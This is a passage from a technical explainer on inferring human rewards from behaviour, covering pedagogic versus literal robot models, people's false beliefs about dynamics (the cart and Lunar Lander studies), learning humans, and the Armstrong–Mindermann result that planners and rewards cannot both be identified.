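| Human and robot | Teacher always signals | Teacher crosses 3/4 of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic human, pedagogic robot | 1.5 | 1.125 |
| Pedagogic human, literal robot | 1 | 1 |
| Literal human, literal robot | 1 | 1 |
| Literal human, pedagogic robot | 0.75 | 0.75 |

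The literal robot scores 1 with everyone because it always crosses. The pedagogic robot stays on the pavement unless it has seen the person cross the grass. This works well with a teacher, but with a literal human the robot misses half the good opportunities.

The second inequality is the most likely to fail with real people, because someone who tries to teach can do worse than if they had simply done the task. Suppose there are two reward functions and two possible demonstrations, and a literal human picks the demonstration that matches their reward 90% of the time. Researchers often assume that a teacher picks a demonstration with probability proportional to the exponential of the probability the literal robot would then assign to the true reward. Such a teacher picks the matching demonstration only exp(0.9) / (exp(0.9) + exp(0.1)) ≈ 69% of the time. Both robots guess the reward that matches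 the demonstration, so both are right 69% of the time with the teacher and 90% of the time with the literal human. The literal robot with a teacher therefore does worse than the pedagogic robot with a non-teacher, which reverses the ranking. This teacher does worse because it chooses too randomly, but a person with a false idea of how the robot learns could also do worse by teaching than by simply doing the task.

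### The worst case and the average

Milli and Dragan conclude that a literal robot may be safer. The ranking supports this if "safer" means a better worst case. Each robot does worst with a literal human, and the literal robot does at least as well as the pedagogic one with such a human. The literal robot's payoff also depends less on whether the human is literal or pedagogic, because both its payoffs lie between the pedagogic robot's two.

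But the ranking does not show that the literal robot is better on average. The paper does not make this comparison, but some invented payoffs are enough to show the difference:

| | With a pedagogic human | With a literal human | Average if both are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic robot | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.725 |
| Literal robot | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.575 |

These numbers satisfy all three inequalities, yet the pedagogic robot does much better on average. It gains 0.35 when the person is teaching and loses only 0.05 when they aren't, so it is the better choice if more than one person in eight is a teacher.

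Which robot does better on the grass errand depends on how many people teach and how often teachers signal. If half of the people teach and teachers always signal, the pedagogic robot averages 1.125 points and the literal robot averages 1. If teachers cross the grass only three quarters of the time, the pedagogic robot's average falls to 0.94, below the literal robot's. The pedagogic robot does better only if more than a third of people are teachers when teachers always signal, or more than two thirds when they signal three quarters of the time.

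Milli and Dragan also say the ranking shows that misspecification is worse in one direction than the other. One mismatched pair does have a lower payoff than the other, but the two pairs differ in the human as well as the robot. The literal robot with a teacher may score well because the teacher's demonstrations are good, even if the robot fails to use much of the information in them. In the invented example, using the wrong robot lowers the payoff by 0.35 with a teacher and by 0.05 with a literal human, so by this measure taking a teacher literally is the worse mistake.

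A designer usually can't choose who will use the robot. For a given person, the theory implies only that a robot with the correct model of that person does at least as well as one with the wrong model. To choose between the two robots, the designer needs to know how many users teach, how well they do it, and how closely they match the model of a teacher.

### The coloured tiles again

Milli and Dragan tested a literal robot and a pedagogic robot on the demonstrations that Ho and colleagues had collected on the grid of coloured tiles. One group of people had just been doing the task, while the other had also been teaching a partner. Each robot was given both groups' demonstrations. It started with equal probability on all eight reward functions, updated the probabilities after every step, and guessed the reward function that was most likely at the end. They scored each robot by how often its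 guess was correct.

The literal robot modelled the human as taking Boltzmann-rational steps towards the goal, and the pedagogic robot modelled the human as Ho and colleagues' teacher, who earns a bonus for being understood. Milli and Dragan used the parameter values that Ho and colleagues had found best fit the demonstrations. This gave the pedagogic robot an advantage it would not have with new people, because its model had already been fitted to the people in the test.

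The theory and the data put the pairs in different orders:

| Place | Order in the theory | Order with real demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Teacher, pedagogic robot | Teacher, literal robot |
| 2 | Teacher, literal robot | Teacher, pedagogic robot |
| 3 | Non-teacher, literal robot | Non-teacher, literal robot |
| 4 | Non-teacher, pedagogic robot | Non-teacher, pedagogic robot |

As the theory predicts, the pedagogic robot with non-teachers did significantly worse than the literal robot with teachers. Surprisingly, the literal robot did at least as well as the pedagogic robot even with people who were trying to teach. When Milli and Dragan replaced the real people with simulated ones who followed the models exactly, the pedagogic robot with a pedagogic human did best. The pedagogic robot therefore lost its advantage because real teachers differ from the model of a teacher.

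Milli and Dragan conclude from the results that the robot should be literal whether or not the person is teaching. The evidence is weaker for teachers, because the literal robot's lead with them was not statistically significant, and the pedagogic robot might be slightly better with them. But the pedagogic robot's model was designed for teachers and adjusted to these particular people, so it should have had a clear advantage, and it showed none.

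The task may also have helped the literal robot. No colour could have a positive value, as in Ho and colleagues' test of an IRL algorithm, so the robot could not mistake a teacher's loops for evidence that a colour was rewarding. A robot in a home or a car would usually have to consider a much wider range of reward functions.

### Teachers who are only partly teaching

One possible explanation is that some people in the teaching group weren't teaching, or taught only some of the time. According to the ranking, this should hurt the pedagogic robot more than the literal one, because the pedagogic robot's performance differs more between teachers and non-teachers. Milli and Dragan tested this explanation in two ways.

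They first tested which model fitted each person better. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the people who were just doing the task, but the pedagogic model was better for only 70.0% of those who were supposed to teach. They then simulated people who followed the pedagogic model 70% of the time and the literal model otherwise. The pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, about ten percentage points lower than with perfect simulated teachers. The literal robot's accuracy hardly changed.

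They then allowed people to switch between teaching and doing from one step to the next:

P(action) = α × P(action | teaching) + (1 − α) × P(action | doing)

Here α is the probability that the person picks a given step as a teacher. When everyone had the same α, 0.5 fitted the teaching group best, but even 0.01 and 0.99 fitted far better than either pure model. This is probably because each pure model gives almost zero probability to some of the steps people took, and one such step makes the whole path very improbable under that model. Adding a small share of the other model prevents that.

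People also differed a lot. When Milli and Dragan estimated α separately for each person, the values tended to form two clusters. The pedagogic robot was still 97% accurate with simulated people who all had α = 0.5, but its accuracy fell to 90% with simulated people who had the individual estimates. The literal robot was unaffected in both cases. A pedagogic robot can therefore look reliable when a designer tests it on an average teacher, but do noticeably worse with a realistic mixture of people.

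However, partial teaching cannot explain the whole result. In the simulations, a pedagogic robot with 90% accuracy would still beat the literal robot. That did not happen with real people, so real teachers must differ from both models in some other way. Milli and Dragan don't identify the difference. They argue that the best reason to prefer the literal robot is that it seems to handle such unknown differences better.

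Two deviations from the pedagogic model are plausible. As Ho and colleagues point out, real teachers rarely know exactly what the observer believes after each step. The people in the experiment were also teaching another person, who might not have learned like the literal robot in the model. Either deviation would mislead a pedagogic robot, because it treats every step as a deliberate message. A literal robot expects less information from each step, so a meaningless step misleads it less. But this argument rests on a single task and one set of demonstrations, and with other reward functions the unknown deviations could hurt the literal robot more.

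### Predicting behaviour and inferring rewards

Milli and Dragan tried to give the pedagogic robot a better model of teachers by using the mixture of teaching and doing. The mixture predicted the real teachers' steps far better than either pure model, but the robot's guesses about the reward did not improve. They also write that estimating how pedagogic each person is makes no difference, though the result they report uses the same α for everyone.

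They explain how this can happen by distinguishing two ways of scoring a human model. Its predictive likelihood is the probability it gives to people's behaviour when their reward functions are known. Its inferential likelihood is the probability it gives, by Bayes' rule, to people's true reward functions when only their behaviour is known. A robot that infers rewards needs a model with a high inferential likelihood, but researchers usually fit models by predictive likelihood, and a model that scores better on one can score worse on the other.

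Their proof uses two reward functions, three possible behaviours and nine observations. For concreteness, let the behaviours be taking the left, middle or right path:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed with reward 1 | 2 times | 1 time | never |
| Observed with reward 2 | never | 2 times | 4 times |
| Both models, reward 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Model 1, reward 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
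| Model 2, reward 2 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model 1 matches the observed frequencies exactly. Its predictive likelihood is (2/3)⁶ × (1/3)³ ≈ 0.0033, four times model 2's likelihood of (2/3)⁴ × (1/3)⁵ ≈ 0.0008.

For the inferential likelihood, the robot starts with equal belief in the two reward functions. Under both models, the left path shows with certainty that the person has reward 1 and the right path that they have reward 2, so these six observations contribute a factor of 1 and only the three middle paths affect the result. Under model 1, both rewards make the middle path equally likely, so the robot gives each a probability of 1/2 and the inferential likelihood is (1/2)³ = 0.125. Under model 2, the robot gives reward 1 a probability of 1/3 and reward 2 a probability of 2/3. One of the three people who took the middle path had reward 1 and two had reward 2, so the inferential likelihood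 is (1/3) × (2/3)² ≈ 0.148. Model 2 is therefore better at inferring rewards, even though it is worse at predicting behaviour.

The paper misprints the last figure as (1/3) × (2/3)³, and Milli (2022) repeats the error in a doctoral thesis, *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*. The exponent should be 2, because only two people with reward 2 took the middle path. The proof would fail with the printed figure, which is about 0.099 and so less than 0.125, but the claim holds with the correct exponent.

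The example depends on a second error, in the robot's prior. The robot considers the two reward functions equally likely, but six of the nine people have reward 2. Model 2 happens to compensate by exaggerating how often people with reward 2 take the middle path. If the robot started with the correct probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, the inferential likelihood would be 0.148 for model 1 and 0.128 for model 2, so the better predictor would also be better at inference. On the coloured tiles, everyone played all eight reward functions and the robot's prior was uniform, so a wrong prior probably doesn't explain why the pedagogic robot did badly there.

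The two scores can still disagree when the prior is correct. Suppose that 80% of people with reward 1 take route A, compared with 20% of people with reward 2. Everyone opens a gate on the way, and 90% of each group use their right hand. One model has the correct figure for the hand but treats the choice of route as a coin toss. Another has the correct figures for the route but treats the choice of hand as a coin toss. The first model predicts behaviour better, giving observations a geometric mean probability of about 0.36, against 0.30 for the second. But a robot that uses the first model learns nothing about the reward, because the choice of hand doesn't depend on the reward and the model treats the route as a coin toss.

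Similarly, a model of teaching could gain a lot of predictive likelihood by describing how people loop and backtrack, even if these habits are weak evidence about which colours are safe.

Milli and Dragan suggest fitting human models by inferential likelihood instead, but this is harder to compute. For each demonstration, the robot must work out how likely that demonstration is under every possible reward function, not just the true one. This is manageable with eight reward functions, but not when the reward function has many continuous parameters.

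Dragan (2023), in the talk *Optimized Misalignment*, still called it likely that improving human models will improve the rewards that robots learn. The talk described a guarantee of this kind, but it requires people's behaviour to depend on the reward parameters in a particular mathematical way (log-concavity), which Dragan said is probably not quite true of humans. Without such an assumption, a designer has to check both how well a model predicts behaviour and how well it recovers known rewards.

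### Better teachers or better models of teachers

Milli and Dragan suggest making robots easier to teach. A robot that expects teaching needs a detailed model of the person, and they worry that designers will replace the hard problem of writing down a reward function with the equally hard problem of writing down a model of humans. They think simpler robots may be better if people find it easier to understand how those robots learn. In the ranking, this means keeping the literal robot and moving the person from H0 to H1. In the thesis, Milli instead concludes from the study that a simple model, in which people choose roughly what is best for their reward, is robust even when people may be teaching.

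In later work, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell and Knox (2025) tried to bring people's choices closer to what an algorithm assumes. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually learns a reward function from people's comparisons between two pieces of behaviour. The researchers showed people the quantities that the assumed model uses, trained them to follow the model, or changed the wording of the question. Each method had a significant effect for at least one model of preferences. The study used comparisons rather than demonstrations, and its aim was to make people match the model, not to make them teach. But the results support the more general idea that designers can reduce misspecification by changing how people give feedback.

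Defenders of the pedagogic robot can reply that the literal robot may be reliable because it learns so little from each action. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove a limit on how much a literal robot can learn from an action that is also among the best for another goal. In the grass example, their formula limits the literal robot's belief that grass is not fine to 2/3 after one walk on the pavement, even if the person never makes a mistake. If the person keeps taking the pavement, that belief rises to 4/5 after the second walk and 32/33 after the fifth. A patient teacher can therefore get past the limit by repeating the demonstration, but not in a task where the robot has to act after seeing only one.

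A robot could also allow for both kinds of people. Suppose it believes that half of all people are literal and half are teachers who always signal. People for whom grass is fine would then cross it three quarters of the time on average, so after one walk on the pavement the robot's belief that grass is fine is 1/5. Over several walks, it can also learn which kind of person it is watching. If its estimate of how many people teach is correct and its models of both kinds are accurate, this robot is the best response to the whole population, so on average neither the literal nor the pedagogic robot can do better.

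This guarantee requires accurate models, and the models were inaccurate on the coloured tiles. Milli and Dragan gave the pedagogic robot a mixture model that allowed for both teaching and doing, but it did not help. The mixture combined the same two models step by step and used one value of α for everyone, so a robot with a better model of teaching, fitted to each person, might still do better. Ho and colleagues' simulated observer, which inferred both the reward and whether the person was teaching, did learn more from teachers. That alone doesn't show that a better model helps, because literal robots also learn more from teachers.

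The robot would also have to change its interpretation when the evidence shows that a person isn't teaching. Current language models do this only partly. In *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026), three models followed instructions from a speaker who left out details. When feedback suggested that filling in those details from context was a mistake, the models still did so in 70% to 92% of cases.

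## When the person is wrong about what their actions do

A woman is pushing a cart along a track that starts at 0 and has targets at 2 and 4. Each push moves the cart two cells, but she believes it moves one. She must choose the number of pushes in advance, so she can't correct a mistake on the way. She wants the cart at 2, so she plans two pushes, and the cart ends up at 4. A robot that assumes she knows how the cart works concludes that she wanted it at 4.

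She planned well, but for a different cart. Researchers call a person's own belief about what each action does their internal dynamics. The real dynamics are the transition probabilities of the actual task. The number of pushes she plans depends on both her target and her internal dynamics:

| | Believes a push moves 2 cells | Believes a push moves 1 cell |
|---|---|---|
| Wants 2 | 1 push | 2 pushes |
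| Wants 4 | 2 pushes | 4 pushes |

Two pushes can mean that her target is 4 and she knows how the cart moves, or that her target is 2 and she is mistaken about how it moves. Suppose the robot considers the targets equally likely and gives the false belief a probability of 10%. After seeing two pushes, it also gives the target at 2 a probability of 10%. The same would happen with any other starting probability for the false belief, so the pushes don't help the robot choose between the two explanations.

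The false belief causes trouble only because she can't adjust. If she watched the cart after each push, she would see it reach 2 after the first, then stop pushing if she wanted 2 and push again if she wanted 4. A robot that assumed she knew how the cart moves would then infer her goal correctly in both cases. The robot's error therefore depends on the task as well as on how wrong the person is. Fast or heavy machines are harder to correct because they keep moving while the person decides. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) gives the examples of hitting a tennis ball into the net and skidding on an icy road, and cites a classic study in which people judged the paths of moving objects as if inertia were weak or absent.

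### Fitting the person's beliefs

Reddy and colleagues still assume that people plan nearly optimally, but according to their internal dynamics (what they believe their actions do) instead of the real ones. Their robot first infers the internal dynamics from tasks with known reward functions, then uses them to interpret what the person does on other tasks.

The robot cannot learn the internal dynamics by recording what follows each action, because those records describe the real cart. It has to find the dynamics under which the person's actions would have made sense. Reddy and colleagues assume that the person picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q), which is Boltzmann rationality with β = 1. The Q-values satisfy the soft Bellman equation:

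Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)], where V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a)

Here T is the internal dynamics and R is the known reward. The ordinary Bellman equation uses the value of the best next action. The soft version uses V instead, which also counts the other actions a little. If two actions are worth 2 and 0, the ordinary value is 2 and the soft value is 2.13.

The algorithm adjusts a separate set of Q-values for each task and one set of internal dynamics for all tasks, so as to minimise this cost:

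cost = −Σ log P(observed action) + (ρ/2) Σ δ(s, a)²

The first term is small when the Q-values make the person's actions probable. It can't identify the person's beliefs on its own, because some set of Q-values can explain almost any behaviour. The second term ties the Q-values to the known reward and the internal dynamics by penalising δ, the difference between the two sides of the soft Bellman equation, with ρ setting the strength of the penalty. Since the reward is fixed, the algorithm can explain strange actions only by changing its estimate of what the person believes. When there are infinitely many states, the algorithm checks the equation on a random sample of them.

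The cart shows what this achieves. Suppose the woman chooses between zero and four pushes, and values each choice at minus the distance between her target and where she expects the cart to stop. With β = 1, she is now slightly noisy. An experimenter asks her to take the cart to 4, and she pushes four times. A person who believes in one cell per push does this 64% of the time, and a person who believes in two cells does it 1.4% of the time. A robot that started undecided between these beliefs is now 98% sure that she holds the false one. She then chooses a target herself and pushes twice:

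| What the robot assumes about her beliefs | Probability that she wants 2 |
|---|---|
| She knows that a push moves 2 cells | 12% |
| Either belief is equally likely | 41% |
| Either was equally likely before the known trip to 4 | 83% |
| She believes that a push moves 1 cell | 85% |

Once the robot has the internal dynamics, it can put them into an ordinary IRL algorithm in place of the real ones. It can also help the person without inferring a reward function, by predicting the state they expect their action to reach and carrying out whichever action will actually come closest to producing it. If the cart also had a gentle push that moved it one cell, the robot could replace each of her full pushes with a gentle one, and the cart would stop at 2. This kind of help works only if some available action has roughly the effect that the person intended.

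### Why the robot needs known rewards

Without the known trip to 4, the robot would have to infer both the reward and the beliefs from the same two pushes. Reddy and colleagues say their algorithm can in principle learn when the rewards are unknown, but that not knowing them usually makes it too hard to find the correct internal dynamics.

One known task may not be enough either. If she pushes four times to take the cart to 4, she may believe that each push moves it one cell, or that it stays still for three pushes and jumps to 4 on the fourth. If the experimenter also asks her to take the cart to 2 and she pushes twice, the second belief no longer fits her actions. In general, an algorithm given only one task can fit the person's actions by attributing to them the belief that each action leads to the best possible state for that task. Several tasks with different goals rule this out.

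Reddy and colleagues also tried a restriction they call the action intent prior, which requires the believed effect of an action to be the real effect of some available action. The woman could then believe that a full push does what a gentle push does, but not that it moves the cart three cells. The restriction suits a person who has mixed up the buttons, but not someone who is wrong about the cart's weight, unless another button happens to have the effect they expect.

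### Tests on simulated people

In the first simulation, the person moved around a grid of 49 squares, any of which could be the target. One simulated person had the four direction buttons mixed up in the same way everywhere, and another had a mix-up that varied from square to square. The algorithm received 1,000 demonstrations for each training task. It recovered the beliefs more accurately with more tasks and when the mix-up was the same everywhere. The action intent prior helped in that case but had mixed effects when the mix-up varied.

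Another simulated person steered a point towards a target in a square. They believed the arrow keys set the point's velocity, but the keys set its acceleration. Without help, the point swung back and forth around the target or left the square. The algorithm correctly inferred the person's belief, including their assumption that the point had no inertia, and with its help the point usually went straight to the target.

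In the only experiment that tested reward inference, Reddy and colleagues returned to the grid with the uniform mix-up and ran an IRL algorithm based on maximum causal entropy. They scored each inferred reward function by how much true reward a robot earned by acting on it. The algorithm failed when it used the real dynamics but recovered accurate rewards when it used the fitted ones. They also adapted a method from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016), which learns rewards and dynamics from the same demonstrations. That method did better than chance but much worse than fitting the beliefs first. Reddy and colleagues connect the result with Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that biases cannot be separated from wants using behaviour alone.

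The comparison shows how valuable the known tasks are, but it is slightly uneven because the joint method did not have them. The simulated person also behaved exactly as the algorithm assumed, holding one fixed false belief and planning nearly optimally.

### Twelve people landing a spacecraft

To test whether real people fit this description, Reddy and colleagues asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player uses a main engine and two side thrusters to try to land a spacecraft between two flags. The flags could be in nine places, which gave nine tasks with known rewards. After 9 to 18 practice rounds, each person played 45 rounds without help and 45 with it. Some had the help first and others second.

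Seven settings govern the physics of the game, including engine power and game speed. The algorithm looked for settings under which people's unassisted play would have been closer to optimal. Speed mattered far more than the other six, and the best-fitting speed was slower than the real one. During the assisted rounds, the computer replaced each of the player's actions with the one whose effect in the real game would be closest to what the player would have expected in the slower game.

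People landed successfully more often and crashed less often with this help, and both differences were highly significant (p < 0.0001). The number of actions they took per minute rose from 18 to 84, which let them steady the craft. They also rated their agreement with several statements on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Statement | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| "My intended actions were carried out" | 2.75 | 5.25 |
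| "My actions were carried out" | 4.83 | 5.50 |
| "I intuitively understood the physics of the game" | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| "I landed between the flags" | 1.92 | 4.00 |

All of these differences were significant except the one in the second row. The ratings support the idea of a false belief, because players felt that the game did what they meant even though the computer was overriding their button presses.

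The result may have a simpler explanation, though. The help reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, and a slower craft may be easier to land whatever the player believes about it. Slow reactions could also produce the same fit, because a player who knows exactly how fast the craft falls but needs half a second to respond plays much like someone who thinks it falls more slowly. Help that just slowed the craft down would have been a useful comparison, but the study compared the method only with no help.

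The study also doesn't show that the algorithm can fit individual beliefs. Reddy and colleagues trained the assistance for each player on earlier players' unassisted rounds, then checked that the player's own rounds led to the same model. This could mean that people share the same misconception, or that a model dominated by one setting is too coarse to capture their differences. The experimenters also always knew the players' goal, so the study only tests help with steering. The evidence that the method recovers what a mistaken person wants comes from the simulated grid.

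### Bad beliefs or bad planning

The method attributes every systematic error to a false belief. This is sometimes harmless. Suppose the woman knows exactly how the cart moves but habitually pushes twice as often as necessary. She pushes four times to reach 4 and twice to reach 2. The robot wrongly infers that she believes each push moves the cart one cell, but it still infers her targets correctly, because her habit leads to the same pushes on every task as that false belief would.

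Other planning errors do not carry over like this. Suppose she knows how far each push moves the cart but can't plan more than two pushes ahead. The experimenter asks her to take the cart to 8, and she pushes twice and stops at 4. The robot concludes that she thinks each push moves the cart four cells. Later she wants the cart at 2 and correctly pushes once. Because the robot has corrected for the wrong error, it now considers 4 the more likely target. A robot that assumed she knew how the cart moves would have been right.

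More known tasks could reveal the problem. If she also made trips to 2 and 4, with one and two pushes, no single distance per push would fit all three trips. But a robot with a more flexible model of her beliefs could still fit them all by assuming she thinks the track ends at 4. Reddy and colleagues raise a similar possibility: people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simplified version because the full one takes too much thought. Their own models of beliefs had at most seven parameters for tasks with continuous states, and they say larger ones would need better restrictions.

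A robot can instead consider false beliefs and planning biases together, as Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) had already proposed in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. The false beliefs in their examples concern facts about the world, such as whether a restaurant is open. The bias is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away is valued at 1/(1 + kd) of its size. With k = 1 and steps of a day, a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which feels like $55. A month in advance they prefer the $110, because $100 in 30 days feels like $3.23 and $110 in 31 days feels like $3.44. A naive person does not foresee this reversal, while a sophisticated person does and plans around it.

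In one example, a person takes the shortest route toward a vegetarian café but goes into a donut shop on the way. The person may be naive and have given in to temptation. Or they may have wanted donuts all along, and either not known about a closer branch or preferred this one. The robot assigns a prior probability to each combination of preferences, beliefs and biases, then uses Bayes' rule to update these probabilities based on what the person did.

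This can reverse the usual conclusion. Evans and colleagues gave their model three trips by the same person. On two trips the person chose donuts, and on the other they took a long route to the café that avoided the donut shop. The model assigned a 59% probability to the person preferring the café, while a model without the bias inferred a preference for donuts. When 50 people judged the same trips, 54% chose the café (95% confidence interval ±7 points), which is also compatible with an even split.

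In another experiment, people wrote their own explanations of single trips. The three most likely kinds of explanation were the same for people and the model, with false beliefs and simple preferences ranked above temptation in both cases. This suggests that the model's inferences about such stories are roughly like people's. It can't show that the inferences are true, because the walkers were invented and had no preferences to check against. Evans and colleagues list a better standard among their priorities.

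Their robot does not need tasks with known rewards, but its conclusions depend more on its priors. The 59% rose when Evans and colleagues gave random errors a lower prior probability. The cart is the extreme case, in which the conclusion depends entirely on the prior.

### Mistakes about the present situation

People can know what the controls do and still misjudge where they are. *Assisted Perception* (Reddy, Levine and Dragan, 2020) applies the earlier study's approach to this kind of error. Its assistant learns how a person perceives the current state by finding the beliefs that would make sense of their actions in past attempts, given what they said afterwards they were trying to do. It then changes what the person sees so that they arrive at the right belief. The assistant does not try to infer the reward function, and once it has learned how the person perceives things, it does not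 need to know the task.

Twelve people tried it on four tasks, two of which used biases that the assistant knew in advance:

- People identified handwritten digits from one row of pixels at a time. They were right 74.2% of the time when the assistant chose the rows and 71.7% when the order was random, a small but significant difference.
- In a driving game with delayed pictures, the assistant showed a prediction of the present instead of an old image. People stayed on the road significantly more often.
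- In a small grid, people worked out their position from descriptions of nearby objects, but their maps left some objects out. The assistant learned to stop mentioning those objects, and people reached their goals faster.
- In a variant of Lunar Lander, the assistant learned to exaggerate a tilt indicator, and players kept the craft more level.

In the last two tasks, everyone used the trained assistant after playing without it, so practice may have contributed to their improvement. Reddy and colleagues argue against this because performance improved sharply when the assistant was introduced.

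The two lander studies explain people's crashes differently. In the first, players behaved as if the game were slower than it was, and in the second, as if the craft were more level than it was. Both explanations may be true. But each algorithm could consider only the kind of error its designers had given it, and each found such an error and improved people's play. Better performance is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm has identified what people believe. The 2020 study acknowledges that nobody could measure the players' beliefs, so the improvement might have come from something else about the assistance. In tests with simulated people, whose beliefs were available, the assistant did make those beliefs more accurate.

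### People who are still learning

Both methods assume that the way a person gets things wrong stays the same, but it usually changes when the person is new to a task. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, simulated people who start with no idea how good each action is, choose Boltzmann-rationally according to their current estimates, and update those estimates after every attempt.

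The simulated people moved around a 5 × 5 grid on which their steps sometimes slipped sideways. There were 25 possible reward functions, so a robot with no information would give the true one a probability of 4%. After 181 attempts by a learner, a robot that treated the learner as experienced gave the true reward function a probability barely above 4%. A robot that treated an experienced person as a learner did about as badly.

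The first attempts misled the robot most because a beginner's early moves reflect ignorance, which the robot interprets as preference. The robot's model becomes more accurate as the learner improves, which is a good reason to let people practise before recording them. Reddy and colleagues gave people 9 to 18 practice rounds with the lander, which may not have been enough for their beliefs to settle.

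The robot does not have to know exactly how the person learns. Giles and Chan varied a parameter, λ, that sets how much a learner relies on the rewards that followed an action rather than on their own estimates of later rewards. When the learner's λ was 0.5, the robot gave the true reward function at least a 20% probability for every value it assumed from 0 to 0.8. It did as badly as a robot that ignored the person's learning only when its assumption was far off.

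The choices people make while learning can also reveal preferences that their later choices don't. Giles and Chan describe a choice between two actions that each give an apple or a banana with equal probability. An experienced person knows that the choice makes no difference, so we can't tell from it which fruit they like. A learner doesn't know this, so if they tend to repeat an action after it gives them an apple, they probably like apples.

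All of these results come from simulations in which the robot knew β, and the λ test used learners from a single family. In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023) try to infer the form of the learning process from data. They describe the person's internal model by a set of numbers, such as an estimate of a robot arm's inertia. They then use recordings of people using a robot for the first time to fit a rule for how these numbers change with each thing the person sees. As in the 2018 study, the modeled person acts nearly optimally given their beliefs, but here those beliefs can change at every step.

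Solving a new planning problem for every step would take too long, so Tian and colleagues approximate the physics as linear and the reward as quadratic, which gives a formula for the person's policy. The robot can then choose movements that correct the person's beliefs faster. In a study with a robot arm, this method helped people learn to control the arm better themselves. It addresses the misspecification by changing the person's beliefs instead of the robot's model, since a person who has learned the real dynamics fits the robot's original assumption.

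### Other ways around the ambiguity

Some later methods try to do without tasks whose rewards are known. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) estimates the reward together with the person's internal model of the dynamics, using a prior over how accurate the person's beliefs probably are. On simulated robot bodies, a strong prior that the demonstrator understood the environment produced robust policies. Such a prior is useful when the goal is a capable robot, but when the goal is to find out what a mistaken person wants, it leads the robot back to thinking the woman wanted 4.

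Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, keep the known rewards but drop the assumption of good planning. They train a model on examples of behaviour paired with the rewards behind it, so that it learns to infer rewards from behaviour without a theory of why people err. The model scored close to the maximum on an earlier benchmark of suboptimal behaviour. However, the new behaviour has to come from the same distribution as the training examples, and a change of task can break this condition, as in the example of the woman who plans only two pushes ahead.

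A robot could also ask the person about the reward. The robot in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) looks for signs that the teaching left part of the reward unclear and uses them to choose its questions, which the person answers by picking one of two trajectories. In the cart example, the robot could show the woman one video of the cart stopping at 2 and another of it stopping at 4, and her answer would not depend on what she thinks a push does.

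Feedback still depends on what the person thinks she is seeing. In an early experiment with human feedback, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because from the camera's angle it looked like a grasp. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes treating the approval as a judgment of what the person believed had happened. If the robot knows that people thought they saw a grasp, it can learn that grasping is good and that they weren't approving of hovering.

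In their model, a person values a video by adding up the features they believe it contains, each weighted by how much they like it. Suppose that in every video people see, they believe the hand is both near the ball and holding it. Their ratings then reveal the combined value of the two features but not the value of either, so the robot cannot tell how good it is to be near the ball without holding it. A second camera angle that shows some of the failed grasps would resolve this. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when people's beliefs about the videos linearly span every combination of features that can occur.

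The proof assumes that the robot knows exactly what people believe about each video. Lang and Forré show that a less exact model of these beliefs is enough if it can represent everything the true model allows and still leaves no ambiguity. They suggest building such models from large pretrained networks, but their work is theoretical and does not test whether those networks represent people's beliefs well enough.

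## Learning the person's planning process from data

A robot that corrects for a person's false belief about the cart still relies on its designer's guess that false beliefs were the problem. People make many kinds of systematic error, often several at once, and nobody has a complete list. The robot could instead learn the person's whole planning process, including any biases, from examples of their behaviour.

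Armstrong and Mindermann (2017; conference version 2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a person's planning process and reward function cannot both be inferred from behaviour without further assumptions. If the planner can be anything, every reward function fits every behaviour.

### A one-line proof

Armstrong and Mindermann assume the robot has complete knowledge of the environment and of the person's policy π, which is more than it could ever have in practice. The robot can therefore already predict everything the person does. It only has to split π into a planner p and a reward function R such that p(R) = π.

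Any reward function can be paired with a planner that outputs π whatever its input. Each such pair reproduces the behaviour exactly, which completes the proof. On the grid with the café and the puddle, a person who always takes the dry route may want the café, hate it, or want nothing and walk that way regardless.

Observing the person in more environments doesn't remove the ambiguity, because a planner that ignores its reward function can reproduce their behaviour in every environment. If the robot could assume the person was optimal, watching them in enough different environments would determine what they want, apart from harmless changes such as doubling every reward.

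The robot also can't rule out high regret by choosing a cautious policy, where regret is the reward it loses compared with the best possible policy. Whatever policy it chooses, some reward function that fits the evidence gives it at least half of the largest possible regret. To see why, take the reward function R with the widest gap, W, between its best and worst policies. If the robot's policy loses x under R, it loses W − x under −R, because the best policy for one is the worst for the other. At least one of these losses is W/2 or more. Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from earlier work on robots that receive corrupted reward signals.

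### Simple explanations

A planner that ignores its reward function looks like a cheat. Scientists usually get rid of such explanations by preferring simpler ones, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the thing. They then give three absurd ways to split any policy:

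| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Follows the observed policy whatever the reward | Zero for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |

Each of these absurd explanations is about as simple as an explanation can be. It needs little more than a program for the person's policy, and no correct split into a planner and a reward function can be much shorter than that program, because running the planner on the reward function produces the policy.

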